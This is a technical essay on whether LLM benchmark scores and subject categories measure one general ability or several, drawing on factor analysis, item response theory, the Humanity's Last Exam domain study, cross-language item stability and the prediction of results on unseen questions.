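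These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the lists using the same table they used to measure the error, and they counted the scores on the list as predictions with no error. The average model has 31 known scores. If five of them are on the list, about a sixth of the errors are zero by definition, and the reported median is about the 40th percentile of the actual prediction errors.

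The same counting rule has a larger effect in their test on new models. For each of 27 models, they revealed some of its scores at random and predicted the others from those and the scores of models released earlier. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, if a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, those ten count as errors of zero, so the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors. The improvement from five revealed scores to ten is therefore partly an effect of the counting rule.

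BenchPress's prediction errors are larger for benchmarks that few models have taken, that have widely varying scores, or that don't correlate closely with any other benchmark. They are also larger for weaker models, models without a reasoning mode, and models unlike any other in the table. The median error for the hardest model to predict is about forty times that for the easiest. A second program estimates how trustworthy each prediction is and can select a fifth of the predictions with a median error of only 1.8 points.

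For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other benchmark in the same category, so that the program had to predict a mathematics score, for instance, without any other mathematics scores. This caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Predictions did get worse when they hid the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their category. Once a model has a few dozen scores, a benchmark that correlates with the target apparently helps prediction more than one with the same subject label.

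### Are broad claims enough?

The claim that "model X is generally strong" is less useful than a list of category scores, because the general factor leaves out how hard each category is for models in general. Someone who knows only that E is 15 points better than average cannot tell that it will score 82 in Python and 57 in debugging. BenchPress's forecast for a benchmark also depends on how other models did on that benchmark, so it can fill a gap in the table but can't predict a category that nobody has tested.

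The errors are also large compared with the differences between leading models. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of all pairs correctly, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart. About 23% of pairs were closer than that. The two reported percentages are medians over benchmarks, but if we treat them as averages, BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the close pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

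People often have to choose between models this close. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. On a benchmark with the same slope as the one that fixes the scale, 0.2 units corresponds to at most 5 points, about the same as BenchPress's median error. On steeper benchmarks it corresponds to more. A buyer who wants to know which of these models is better at a particular kind of work still has to test them on it.

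### The models in the table

Correlations also depend on which models are in the table. If the overall levels of models E to H were five times closer together, at +3, +1, −1 and −3, and their leans stayed the same, the general component's share would fall from 93% to 36%. The contrast between mathematics and coding would become the larger component, at 64%.

Real score tables mix models of very different ability. Epoch AI warns that one of its benchmarks spans models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The order can vary more from test to test when all the models were released within a year or so of each other.

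Krakauer measured part of this effect with 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he removed each benchmark's trend over time, leaving only how a model compared with others of its date, it accounted for 77%. So release date explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

He also divided the models by period, using four of the benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the year to March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This fits the idea that developers have begun to specialise. But each period has only three to eight models, with four in the last, so one unusual model could have caused the decline.

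The benchmarks in his data don't group by subject. With the time trend removed, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) correlated at 0.90 with scores on HumanEval (coding), and scores on MATH (competition mathematics) correlated at 0.86 with scores on GPQA Diamond (science). The weakest correlation, 0.47, was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. A coding test might therefore be a good predictor of a model's GSM8K score. These figures too come from only 19 models.

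The number of factors varies just as much from one table to another. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in three collections.

| Models | Tests | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,452 language models | 57 MMLU subjects | 2 |
| 263 models that convert text to numbers for searching and sorting | 56 tasks | 6 |
| 118 models from nine leaderboards | 114 benchmarks | 8 |

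MMLU's subjects share a format and a source, so it is unsurprising that they need the fewest. An earlier BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, was too sparse for Smola to estimate its correlations well.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They found more than the one-factor studies partly because of how they counted. They kept factors that each explained more variance than an average task, and enough of them to explain 85% of the total. In a random table of this size, more than a dozen components would meet the first criterion. But as in Krakauer's results, tasks of the same type often loaded on different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests, load on different factors, while a test of summarising stories loads on the same factor as a mathematics test. Maimon and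 colleagues suggest that the summarising and mathematics tests both reward exactness.

A factor can even depend on a single developer's models. A table without Claude models might well have no "Claudiness" component, and models trained for some new purpose could add a component that no current table contains. A claim that categories rise and fall together therefore has to include the population of models it covers, just as a capability claim has to include the population of tasks.

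### Size and ability

Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a method that uses only the scores will find one large factor, which may be mistaken for an ability. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size, so size accounts for a good part of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains.

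Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers: model size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with a separate error for each subtask. He also converted the scores to a kind of log-odds that allows for lucky guesses. The analysis then gave three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers mainly counting and simple parsing, the second covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third covers keeping track of changes over many steps.

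The break-up is weaker evidence against a general ability than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the converted scores but without model size, and its three largest factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, were almost the same size as in the version with model size. The break-up therefore seems to come mostly from converting the scores. His method also allows the factors to correlate with each other, so a general tendency could survive as a correlation between the three. Choosing between one general factor and several correlated ones is like choosing whether to describe Model E as "+15 with a lean" or as "+18 and +12".

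Predicting scores on a left-out subtask is a better test. Kearns left out each subtask in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then estimated how scores on the left-out subtask depend on those abilities, using only the models in the bottom 80% on that subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Forecast based on | Average squared error on the left-out subtask |
|---|---|
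| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

(The errors are on the converted scale, not in percentage points.) Scores on other subtasks clearly predict much better than size does. The difference between the first two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Structured capabilities did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and one subtask, working out when someone was free to do something, accounts for about 70% of the difference in the averages. For now there is little reason to think that separating size from ability improves forecasts, though it may make the abilities easier to interpret.

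### What totals leave out

In most of these studies, each benchmark contributes one number per model. Totals correlate more strongly than their parts because averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each part. If every pair of subtasks has a correlation of *r*, then two averages, each over *k* different subtasks, have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Scores in broad categories rise and fall together partly because each score averages over many subtasks. The average correlation between Kearns's individual subtasks is 0.64, and at that level two averages over ten subtasks each would correlate at about 0.95. The correlations between individual subtasks range from 0.93, between two tasks about looking up facts in a list, to 0.11, between judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and working out who is lying. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that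 all the subtasks measure the same thing.

Totals also can't show which items a model fails, so even a perfect correlation between them would be no help in predicting single items.

### Uneven capabilities

The ADeLe paper, which introduces a method for rating how much of each ability an item demands, objects that one to three factors cannot easily account for how uneven language models are. A model may answer graduate-level science questions and then fail a puzzle that most people find easy. Such failures would be hard to explain if one number determined performance.

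The best reply is that factors describe how models differ from one another, so they can miss unevenness within each model. In the small table, all four models score 25 points lower in debugging than in Python. Subtracting each category's average removes this gap, so it can't show up in any component. The first component could explain all of the variance even if every model were extremely uneven, as long as they were all uneven in the same way.

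The results of Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that models share much of their unevenness. They gave ten models pattern puzzles in two forms, as pictures and as strings of symbols. People averaged about 81% on the pictures in an earlier study, and a small pilot group averaged about 44% on the symbols. The models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. This makes them look uneven by human standards, but a factor analysis that includes only models has no human results to compare them with.

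This reply supports the factors but not the broad claim. If "generally strong" means that a model will succeed at whatever a strong person would find easy, the unevenness that models share makes the claim wrong. Some unevenness also differs between models. Scores on the picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, which doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

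How far the general factor will extend to new categories depends on what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark tables look about the same in either case. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, a model's overall level would be a poor guide to its performance on any task its developer had not trained it for.

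## What does item response theory show about the categories inside a benchmark?

Performance within a single benchmark may also reflect one ability or many. If one ability drives the results in all its subjects, the subject scores are just noisier versions of the total. Item response theory (IRT) can test this because it uses answers to individual items, which totals leave out. It estimates the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. LLM researchers have mostly used it to compare models, so most of the evidence concerns which of two models does better in a category.

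### One ability

The two-parameter formula describes each LLM by its latent ability, θ, and each item by two numbers. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which an LLM has a 50% chance of success. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around b.

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose that Model J has an ability of 0 and Model K an ability of 1.

| | Easy item (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard item (a = 2, b = 1) |
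|---|---|---|
| Model J | 73% | 12% |
| Model K | 88% | 50% |

K leads by 15 points on the easy item and 38 on the hard one. It would lead on any item with positive discrimination, because higher ability always raises the chance of success on such items. If the formula held for a whole benchmark, subjects could differ in difficulty and in how widely they separate the models, but the true ranking of the models would be the same in every subject. If the ranking changes between subjects by more than chance can explain, that is evidence that the benchmark measures more than one ability.

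A question with low discrimination may have a wrong answer key, since strong models do no better than weak ones when the key is wrong. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory to pick the most informative MMLU questions for each model. Their 100-question selections contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random selections.

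One common variant, the one-parameter or Rasch formula, gives all items the same discrimination. Another, the three-parameter formula, adds a minimum chance of success for each item to allow for guessing.

### Several abilities

With several abilities, each item has a loading on each of them. For two abilities, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Suppose the abilities are algebra and reading. Model L has an ability of 2 in algebra and 0 in reading, Model M has 0 in algebra and 2 in reading, and b is 1 for every item.

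| Item | Loadings (algebra, reading) | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation in symbols | (2, 0) | 95% | 27% |
| Maya's notebooks | (1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Long story with trivial algebra | (0, 2) | 27% | 95% |

Rankings can now reverse, and the loadings show which categories would capture the reversals. A good category contains items whose loadings are in similar proportions. "Algebra" would be a mediocre category here if it grouped the first two items. The second ability may also be one the test was not meant to measure. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulates tests with one intended ability and one "nuisance" ability. Reading plays that second role in a mathematics test.

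In this formula, strong algebra makes up for weak reading. Cognitive diagnosis models can drop that assumption. They treat each skill as something an AI model either has or lacks, and use a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each item needs.

| Item | Algebra | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve p + n = 12 and 3p + 5n = 46 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maya's notebooks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 46 − 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

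Under the strictest rule, a model needs every skill marked 1 for an item, and lacking one is as bad as lacking all of them. *SkillEval* (2026) gives an example of an item that follows this rule and one that doesn't. On a puzzle about people trading books, models with both required skills succeeded 74% of the time, and models with only one succeeded 22–33% of the time. On an instruction that involved a word count and a dialogue in Urdu, models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, and those with neither 12%.

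Filling in a Q-matrix by hand takes a lot of expert time. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) had a program draft one from the text of 903 hard competition problems in the MATH benchmark, then revised it using the answers of 2,765 LLMs. The draft divided the benchmark's seven official problem types into 28 skills. It filed one problem under complex numbers because the solution contains the equation r³ = 1. The revision based on the LLMs' answers moved that problem to solving equations and ranges of functions, which fits because the solution requires no calculation with complex numbers.

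The resulting profiles suggest differences between skills within mathematics. The average LLM had a 50% chance of having mastered common divisors and multiples, and a 47% chance for vector operations. The figures for DeepSeek models were 58% and 20%. Even LLMs that had mastered all the skills an item needed solved it only 53% of the time on average, compared with 15% for the others. Averaging each model's 28 mastery estimates ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.96.

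### Assumptions and small samples

IRT assumes that once we know a model's abilities, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how this assumption can fail when several questions share a reading passage or a prompt template. Researchers can check for this by looking for correlations between items that remain after subtracting the effect of ability. IRT also assumes that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every model.

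A single ability explains models' performance in some categories much better than in others. In the MMLU data of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the first principal component accounts for 64% of the variance in high-school psychology and is 12.7 times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it accounts for 26% and is only 1.7 times as large as the second. Abstract algebra may therefore test several abilities. But nearly half of its questions didn't separate strong models from weak ones, which would weaken the first component even if the category tested only one ability.

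The bigger practical problem is having too few models. A school test might have a hundred questions and thousands of candidates, while an LLM benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. The error in estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

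With few models, some estimates have no finite value. If every model above a certain ability level solves an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. If no model solves an item, its estimated difficulty also grows without limit.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six LLM benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Estimating several abilities requires even more data. Hofmann and colleagues tried it with 102 models and got worse results than with a single ability per benchmark.

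### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) sorts its questions into eight domains, such as chemistry and humanities. Sharma and colleagues gave its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models. They kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of the questions, and dropped 85 questions that none of these models solved. Average accuracy on the remaining 428 was 17%.

They fitted the two-parameter formula and looked for signs of separate domain abilities in four ways.

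1. They represented each item by its 29 right or wrong answers, calculated the principal components, and measured how much of the variance in the first three the domain labels explain.
2. They subtracted the correlation that a general ability would produce between each pair of items, and compared what was left within domains and between them.
3. They estimated ability separately in the four domains with at least 50 items, and correlated each estimate with overall ability.
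4. They ranked the models by accuracy in each domain and took the median correlation over all 28 pairs of domains.

With only 29 models, domain labels will explain some variance by chance, and noise will keep the domain rankings from matching perfectly, even if each model has a single ability. Sharma and colleagues therefore simulated what these numbers would be in that case. They generated several hundred artificial datasets with 29 models and 428 items, using the item properties they had estimated from the real answers and giving each artificial model one ability across all domains. They counted a real result as evidence of domain abilities only if fewer than 5% of these datasets gave a result as extreme.

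| Measure | Real data | Average with a single ability | Simulations at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by domain labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| Extra correlation within domains (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% |
| Lowest correlation of domain ability with overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Median correlation between domain rankings | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% |

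A single ability would produce the first three results. The third shows why the simulation was necessary, since a correlation of 0.81 could easily be mistaken for evidence of separate abilities.

A negative result means little if the test has low power, that is, a small chance of detecting a difference that exists. To measure the test's power, Sharma and colleagues simulated more datasets in which groups of domains drew on two or three different abilities, and varied the correlation between those abilities from 0.9 to 0. The ranges in this table cover both the two-ability and three-ability versions.

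| True correlation between abilities | Domain labels | Extra correlation | Domain with overall ability | Domain rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 9–12% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 17–21% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 37–57% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 74–85% | 80–97% |

The first measure would probably have detected a correlation of 0.8 or less between domain abilities, so HLE's domains are unlikely to be that distinct. A correlation of 0.9 would usually have gone unnoticed, but it could still matter to a buyer. If abilities follow a bell curve, then at 0.9, in about one pair of models in seven, the model with more true ability in one domain would have less in the other.

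The fourth result is harder to explain. A median of 0.43 means that two domains rank a random pair of models in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with about 75% if there were a single ability. In the simulations, a median that low was typical when abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. But the domain-label measure detected the difference in every simulation with a correlation of 0.5, and it detected none in the real data. The kind of structure that Sharma and colleagues simulated therefore can't easily account for both results.

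Abilities that cut across domains could make rankings differ between domains even when the domain labels explain almost nothing about how items are related. Suppose every domain mixes calculation with recall, but in different proportions. Two chemistry items would then have little more in common than a chemistry item and a history item, but the ranking in a domain with a lot of calculation would still differ from the ranking in one with a lot of recall. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations covered only abilities that follow the domain labels.

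The simulation may also have overestimated how much agreement to expect. It drew abilities from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the real estimates. The middle 80% of the real models lie within 0.9 units of each other, with GPT-4o far below them and two or three models well above. If these outliers account for much of the spread, most of the models are closer together than in the simulation, and their order changes more easily by chance. Chance alone is a less likely explanation, since it would produce a result this extreme only about 2% of the time, even after allowing for four tests.

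The study has other weaknesses. Between 14% and 26% of the discrimination estimates exceeded 5, and Sharma and colleagues capped them at that value. The formula has no term for guessing, although the questions were multiple-choice and models rarely got them right. When the researchers included all 36 models that gave any usable answers, the share explained by domain labels rose to 4.3%. That is just above the 4.2% cutoff for 29 models, but they didn't simulate a new cutoff for 36.

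### Why the strongest models are hardest to compare

An item says most about a model that has an even chance of solving it. If a model is almost certain to succeed or fail, the result is hardly news. IRT expresses this as information, which adds up over the items of a test:

I(θ) = Σ a² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the chance that a model with ability θ solves the item. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√I. An item gives the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability.

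HLE's median discrimination is about 1.5. Suppose two models are half a unit apart in ability, and we want to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.25. At that discrimination, we need about 57 items if their difficulty is near the models' level, and about 315 if they are two units too easy.

For the 428 HLE items, information peaks at an ability of −0.35, near the upper end of the range that holds the middle 80% of the models (−1.14 to −0.26). Information drops sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models are, including Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest estimate. The benchmark contains much harder items, but they add little precision for the strongest models because most of the sharply discriminating items seem to be easier.

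Dividing the test by domain makes this worse, because each domain has only part of the test's information. Four of the eight domains have fewer than 50 items in total. Engineering has the largest share of its information above 0, at 69%, but it has only 18 items. Mathematics has 78 items and humanities 71, with about 41% of their information in that range. HLE's multiple-choice questions therefore provide the least evidence about how the best models differ by subject, which is often what leaderboard readers most want to know.

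The 85 questions that no model solved can't yet be ranked by difficulty because, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, such items all get the same maximum difficulty. Evaluators have to re-estimate item properties as stronger models arrive.

### Patterns that follow the answer key

A second ability found in the data isn't necessarily a skill. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The method places models and items on a map. A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the model's overall level, the item's difficulty and the distance between the model and the item on the map, so models near an item do better on it than their level would predict.

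Some of the differences between models depend on the task. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug is better at logical deduction with three objects. Other differences depend on which answer is correct. In a navigation task, the items form two clusters on the map, one with the 145 items whose answer is "No" and one with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". On Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, two versions of a Mistral model got 109 and 113 of 250 items right. One was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

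In a separate experiment with 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found stronger clustering among items with the same correct answer when they scored the option letters than when they scored the option text. They then estimated how much each model's tendency towards certain answers contributed to its BBH score. Removing this contribution moved the ranks of two models, whose totals differed by 14 items, hundreds of places in opposite directions. Answer tendencies don't fully explain the models' profiles, which remained distinct after the adjustment.

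An older test of deduction called bAbI has a similar problem. Its items ask, for instance, what a wolf named Emily is afraid of, given a list of which animals fear which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that 1,000 of these items form three clusters that match the correct answers almost perfectly, with one cluster for sheep, one for wolf, and one for mouse or cat. A program that looked for subcategories in these results would therefore group the items by answer rather than by kind of deduction.

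### The same items in other languages

Translation directly tests the assumption that item properties stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, estimated item properties separately in each language for 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. About a hundred models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, took each test. This table shows how closely the items' order matched between languages, as a rank correlation averaged over language pairs.

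| Item property | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Chance of guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A question's discrimination in English hardly carries over to Japanese. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language, so estimation noise doesn't explain the difference between languages. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, the questions that best separate models in English may not do so in Japanese. Difficulty was more stable between the languages for science and medicine (0.59 with the one-parameter formula) than for the other MMLU subjects (0.49).

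Dhar and colleagues also checked which items were harder or easier in other languages than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. The typical significant shift was large enough to move a 50% chance of success by about 38 percentage points, so forecasts for individual items based on English results would often be badly wrong.

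Model rankings were more stable. The researchers picked the most informative half of the items in one language, ranked models on those items in another language, and compared the result with the ranking on all the items in that second language. For models they had not used to estimate the item properties, the median correlation was about 0.95 in mathematics. On MMLU it was 0.88 with the one-parameter formula, 0.78 with two parameters and 0.73 with three. The MMLU figures may be lower partly because each selection contained only about 33 questions, compared with 125 in mathematics. IRT wasn't essential for this, because selecting items by their average accuracy also gave 0.88 on MMLU.

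### When does a category deserve its own score?

The items in a category will correlate with each other even if the category measures no distinct ability, because general ability affects them all. To show that a category is distinct, evaluators need to find that its items still correlate after controlling for general ability, and more strongly than they would by chance if there were only one ability and the same number of models and items. A category that fails this test may still be distinct if the test had little power, so evaluators should also report the power.

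What the items share also has to be the skill named in the label. Evaluators can reorder the answer options, reword the questions or ask for free answers. If the group falls apart, it reflected the format. They can also compare the category with outside tests, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* does for MMLU-Pro. It analysed the answers of 72 models to 1,000 questions and found four main factors, which GPT-5 helped to name:

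- formal, quantitative reasoning in several steps
- recall of specialist knowledge
- understanding of concepts
- judgement about cases

Items from the same subject, such as physics or psychology, could load on quite different factors. As the researchers expected, scores on the quantitative items tracked two outside tests, GPQA and a set of olympiad mathematics problems, more closely than scores on the recall and concept items did. These four categories have better support than most subject labels, though the researchers call the evidence descriptive rather than definitive.

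Finally, the category's score has to pass Haberman's test for subscores, which means it must predict results on new items in the category better than the total score does. The test should use models about as strong as those a buyer is choosing between.

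## How well do category scores predict new questions and new tasks?

How well a category score predicts results on a new task depends largely on how different that task is from the tasks the score is based on. The new task may be another item from the same benchmark, an item from a different benchmark in the same subject, or a different kind of task.

A task described as "unseen" may be new only to the model being tested, in which case forecasters already know from other models' results roughly how hard it is. If no model has tried the task, they have to guess its difficulty as well. Many of the most encouraging results come from tasks that other models have already tried.

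### New items from the same category

The simplest way to forecast a model's score on a whole benchmark is to average its scores on a random sample of the items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. With 50 items, the forecast was off by 4.8 percentage points on average, close to the 5 points that random sampling alone would produce for a model with a 70% success rate.

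Results from other models can improve the forecast. Using the full results of three quarters of the models, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark from its results on the 50 items. For the remaining models, the average error fell to 2.9 points. Choosing the items carefully added little. Keeping the best of 10,000 random samples only reduced the error to 2.7 points.

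Some of the error in a sample's average is the same for all models, so it cancels out when you compare two of them. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) calls this part the common shift and defines it as the average error over all models.

Predicting which items a model will fail requires information about the items themselves. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) gets this information from the wording of the questions. The paper uses 11 HELM scenarios of 436 to 29,407 questions each and builds a separate predictor for each in three steps.

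1. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as in EvalTree.
2. A multidimensional IRT model estimates a baseline and several latent abilities for each LLM, and each question's loadings on those abilities.
3. A small neural network learns to predict a question's loadings from the numbers in the first step.

The predictor can then forecast the result of any LLM *i* on a new question *j* from the question's text:

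log-odds of success = αᵢ + uᵢ · φ(eⱼ)

Here αᵢ is the LLM's baseline, uᵢ is its ability profile, eⱼ is the question represented as numbers, and φ is the neural network, which produces the question's loadings.

Shang and colleagues held back a fifth of the questions at a time and measured the forecasts with two kinds of AUC.

- **Question-wise AUC** takes a single question. It is the probability that an LLM that solved the question had a higher forecast than one that failed it.
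- **LLM-wise AUC** takes a single LLM. It is the probability that a question it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed.

Question-wise AUC measures how well a predictor identifies which of two models does better on a question, and LLM-wise AUC measures how well it identifies which questions a model fails. A predictor can score well on the first without using any information about the questions. Suppose it gives Model N an 80% chance of solving each question and Model P a 40% chance, and these match the models' actual success rates. If the models' results are independent, N alone solves a question 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6) and P alone 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). When only one of them succeeds, it is N in 86% of cases, so the question-wise AUC averages 0.86. The LLM-wise AUC is 0.5 for both models because each model has the same forecast for every question.

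Within a scenario, both kinds of AUC were consistently high. The question-wise results were better than forecasts based on each LLM's average accuracy, so a question's text carries some information about which LLMs will solve it. In some scenarios, an ordinary regression on the same numbers, without latent abilities, did about as well.

These results look better than they are because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each set of AUCs instead of the average. Nine tenths of the questions, or of the LLMs, had a lower AUC than the one reported. With 50 LLMs, even random forecasts would have a 90th-percentile question-wise AUC of about 0.61 if half the LLMs solve each question, and about 0.72 if only three do.

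### Another benchmark in the same subject

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detailed profile from one mathematics benchmark predicts results on another. They ran 41 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, on 748 questions from MMLU, 1,351 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. The MATH questions require free-form answers, while the others are multiple-choice.

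Their taxonomy has 35 abilities. Of these, 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability, and 13 are cognitive abilities, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model labeled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. A neural network then estimated each model's level in each ability, from 0 to 1.

The network's forecast for a new item depends on the item's difficulty, which is unknown, so Zhang, Gong and colleagues set it to a neutral 0.5 for every new item and every ability. The forecasts for two new items can therefore differ only if the items have different labels. If an item requires an ability, the forecast is higher when the model's level in that ability is above 0.5 and lower when it is below 0.5.

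The researchers calculated the AUC separately for each model, which makes it comparable to the LLM-wise AUC of Shang and colleagues. Shang and colleagues report averages above 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark and from 0.77 to 0.81 for items from another benchmark. The researchers' results are somewhat better. Their AUC, averaged over 41 models, is about 0.85 within a benchmark, 0.84 between MMLU and MMLU-Pro in either direction, and 0.79 from MMLU to MATH. The AUC falls least between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are closely related, and most from MMLU to MATH, where the answer format changes as well as the questions.

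The paper compares these figures with baselines of 0.5, which are too easy to beat. One baseline predicts the model's overall accuracy for every item. Another is an IRT model with a single ability, which has to treat all new items as equally difficult. Both give all of a model's new items the same forecast, which guarantees an AUC of 0.5, so any label related to difficulty would beat them.

A more demanding baseline would ignore the models' individual profiles and give each new item the average success rate of all 41 models on items with similar labels. If it also reached an AUC of about 0.8, the labels would be useful for predicting which items are hard, but the 41 separate profiles would not improve the predictions. This is plausible because the AUC within a benchmark was between 0.80 and 0.89 for every model, large or small.

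The profiles carry over only moderately well from one benchmark to another. For the 19 abilities with more than ten items in all three benchmarks, Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models. The median rank correlation was 0.66, which means two benchmarks rank two models in the same order on an ability about 74% of the time. That is modest for models that differ so much in overall level. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since an ability may have only a dozen or so items.

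The labels also have gaps. None of the 2,599 mathematics questions is labeled as requiring accurate computational steps, even though that is one of the 35 abilities. About 60% of them are labeled as requiring another ability, combining ideas and judging solutions. Fewer than 35 abilities therefore distinguish one item from another.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues repeated the test within three other subjects of MMLU-Pro, using a separate taxonomy for each.

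| Subject | Abilities | AUC on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12 | 0.78 |
| Physics | 27 | 0.79 |
| Chemistry | 58 | 0.77 |

The taxonomy with 58 abilities predicted no better than the one with 12. This is weak evidence about granularity because the taxonomies cover subjects that also differ in other ways. A proper test would divide the same subject into 12, 27 and 58 abilities and compare the forecasts.

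### A different kind of task

Shang and colleagues also tested each scenario's predictor on the other scenarios, without giving it any results from them. Question-wise AUC varied a lot but remained fairly high for several pairs of scenarios. The predictors from bAbI, the deduction test, and WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, worked comparatively well on other scenarios. LLM-wise AUC dropped much closer to 0.5. Knowing how an LLM did in one scenario therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether it will beat another LLM on a question from a different scenario, but hardly helps in predicting which questions in that scenario it will fail.

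Reporting the 90th percentile strengthens this negative result, because a 90th percentile close to 0.5 means the predictor is near chance or worse for about nine in ten LLMs.

The formula helps to explain why the two measures differ. The baseline αᵢ carries over to the new scenario and ranks the LLMs by how well they did in the old one, much like the predictor that used only the overall levels of N and P. Since αᵢ is the same for all of an LLM's questions, it can't affect LLM-wise AUC, which depends entirely on the neural network's output for the new questions. The positive result may therefore reflect little more than the general factor. Testing this would require comparing the predictor across scenarios with a forecast from average accuracy alone, but Shang and colleagues report this comparison only within scenarios.

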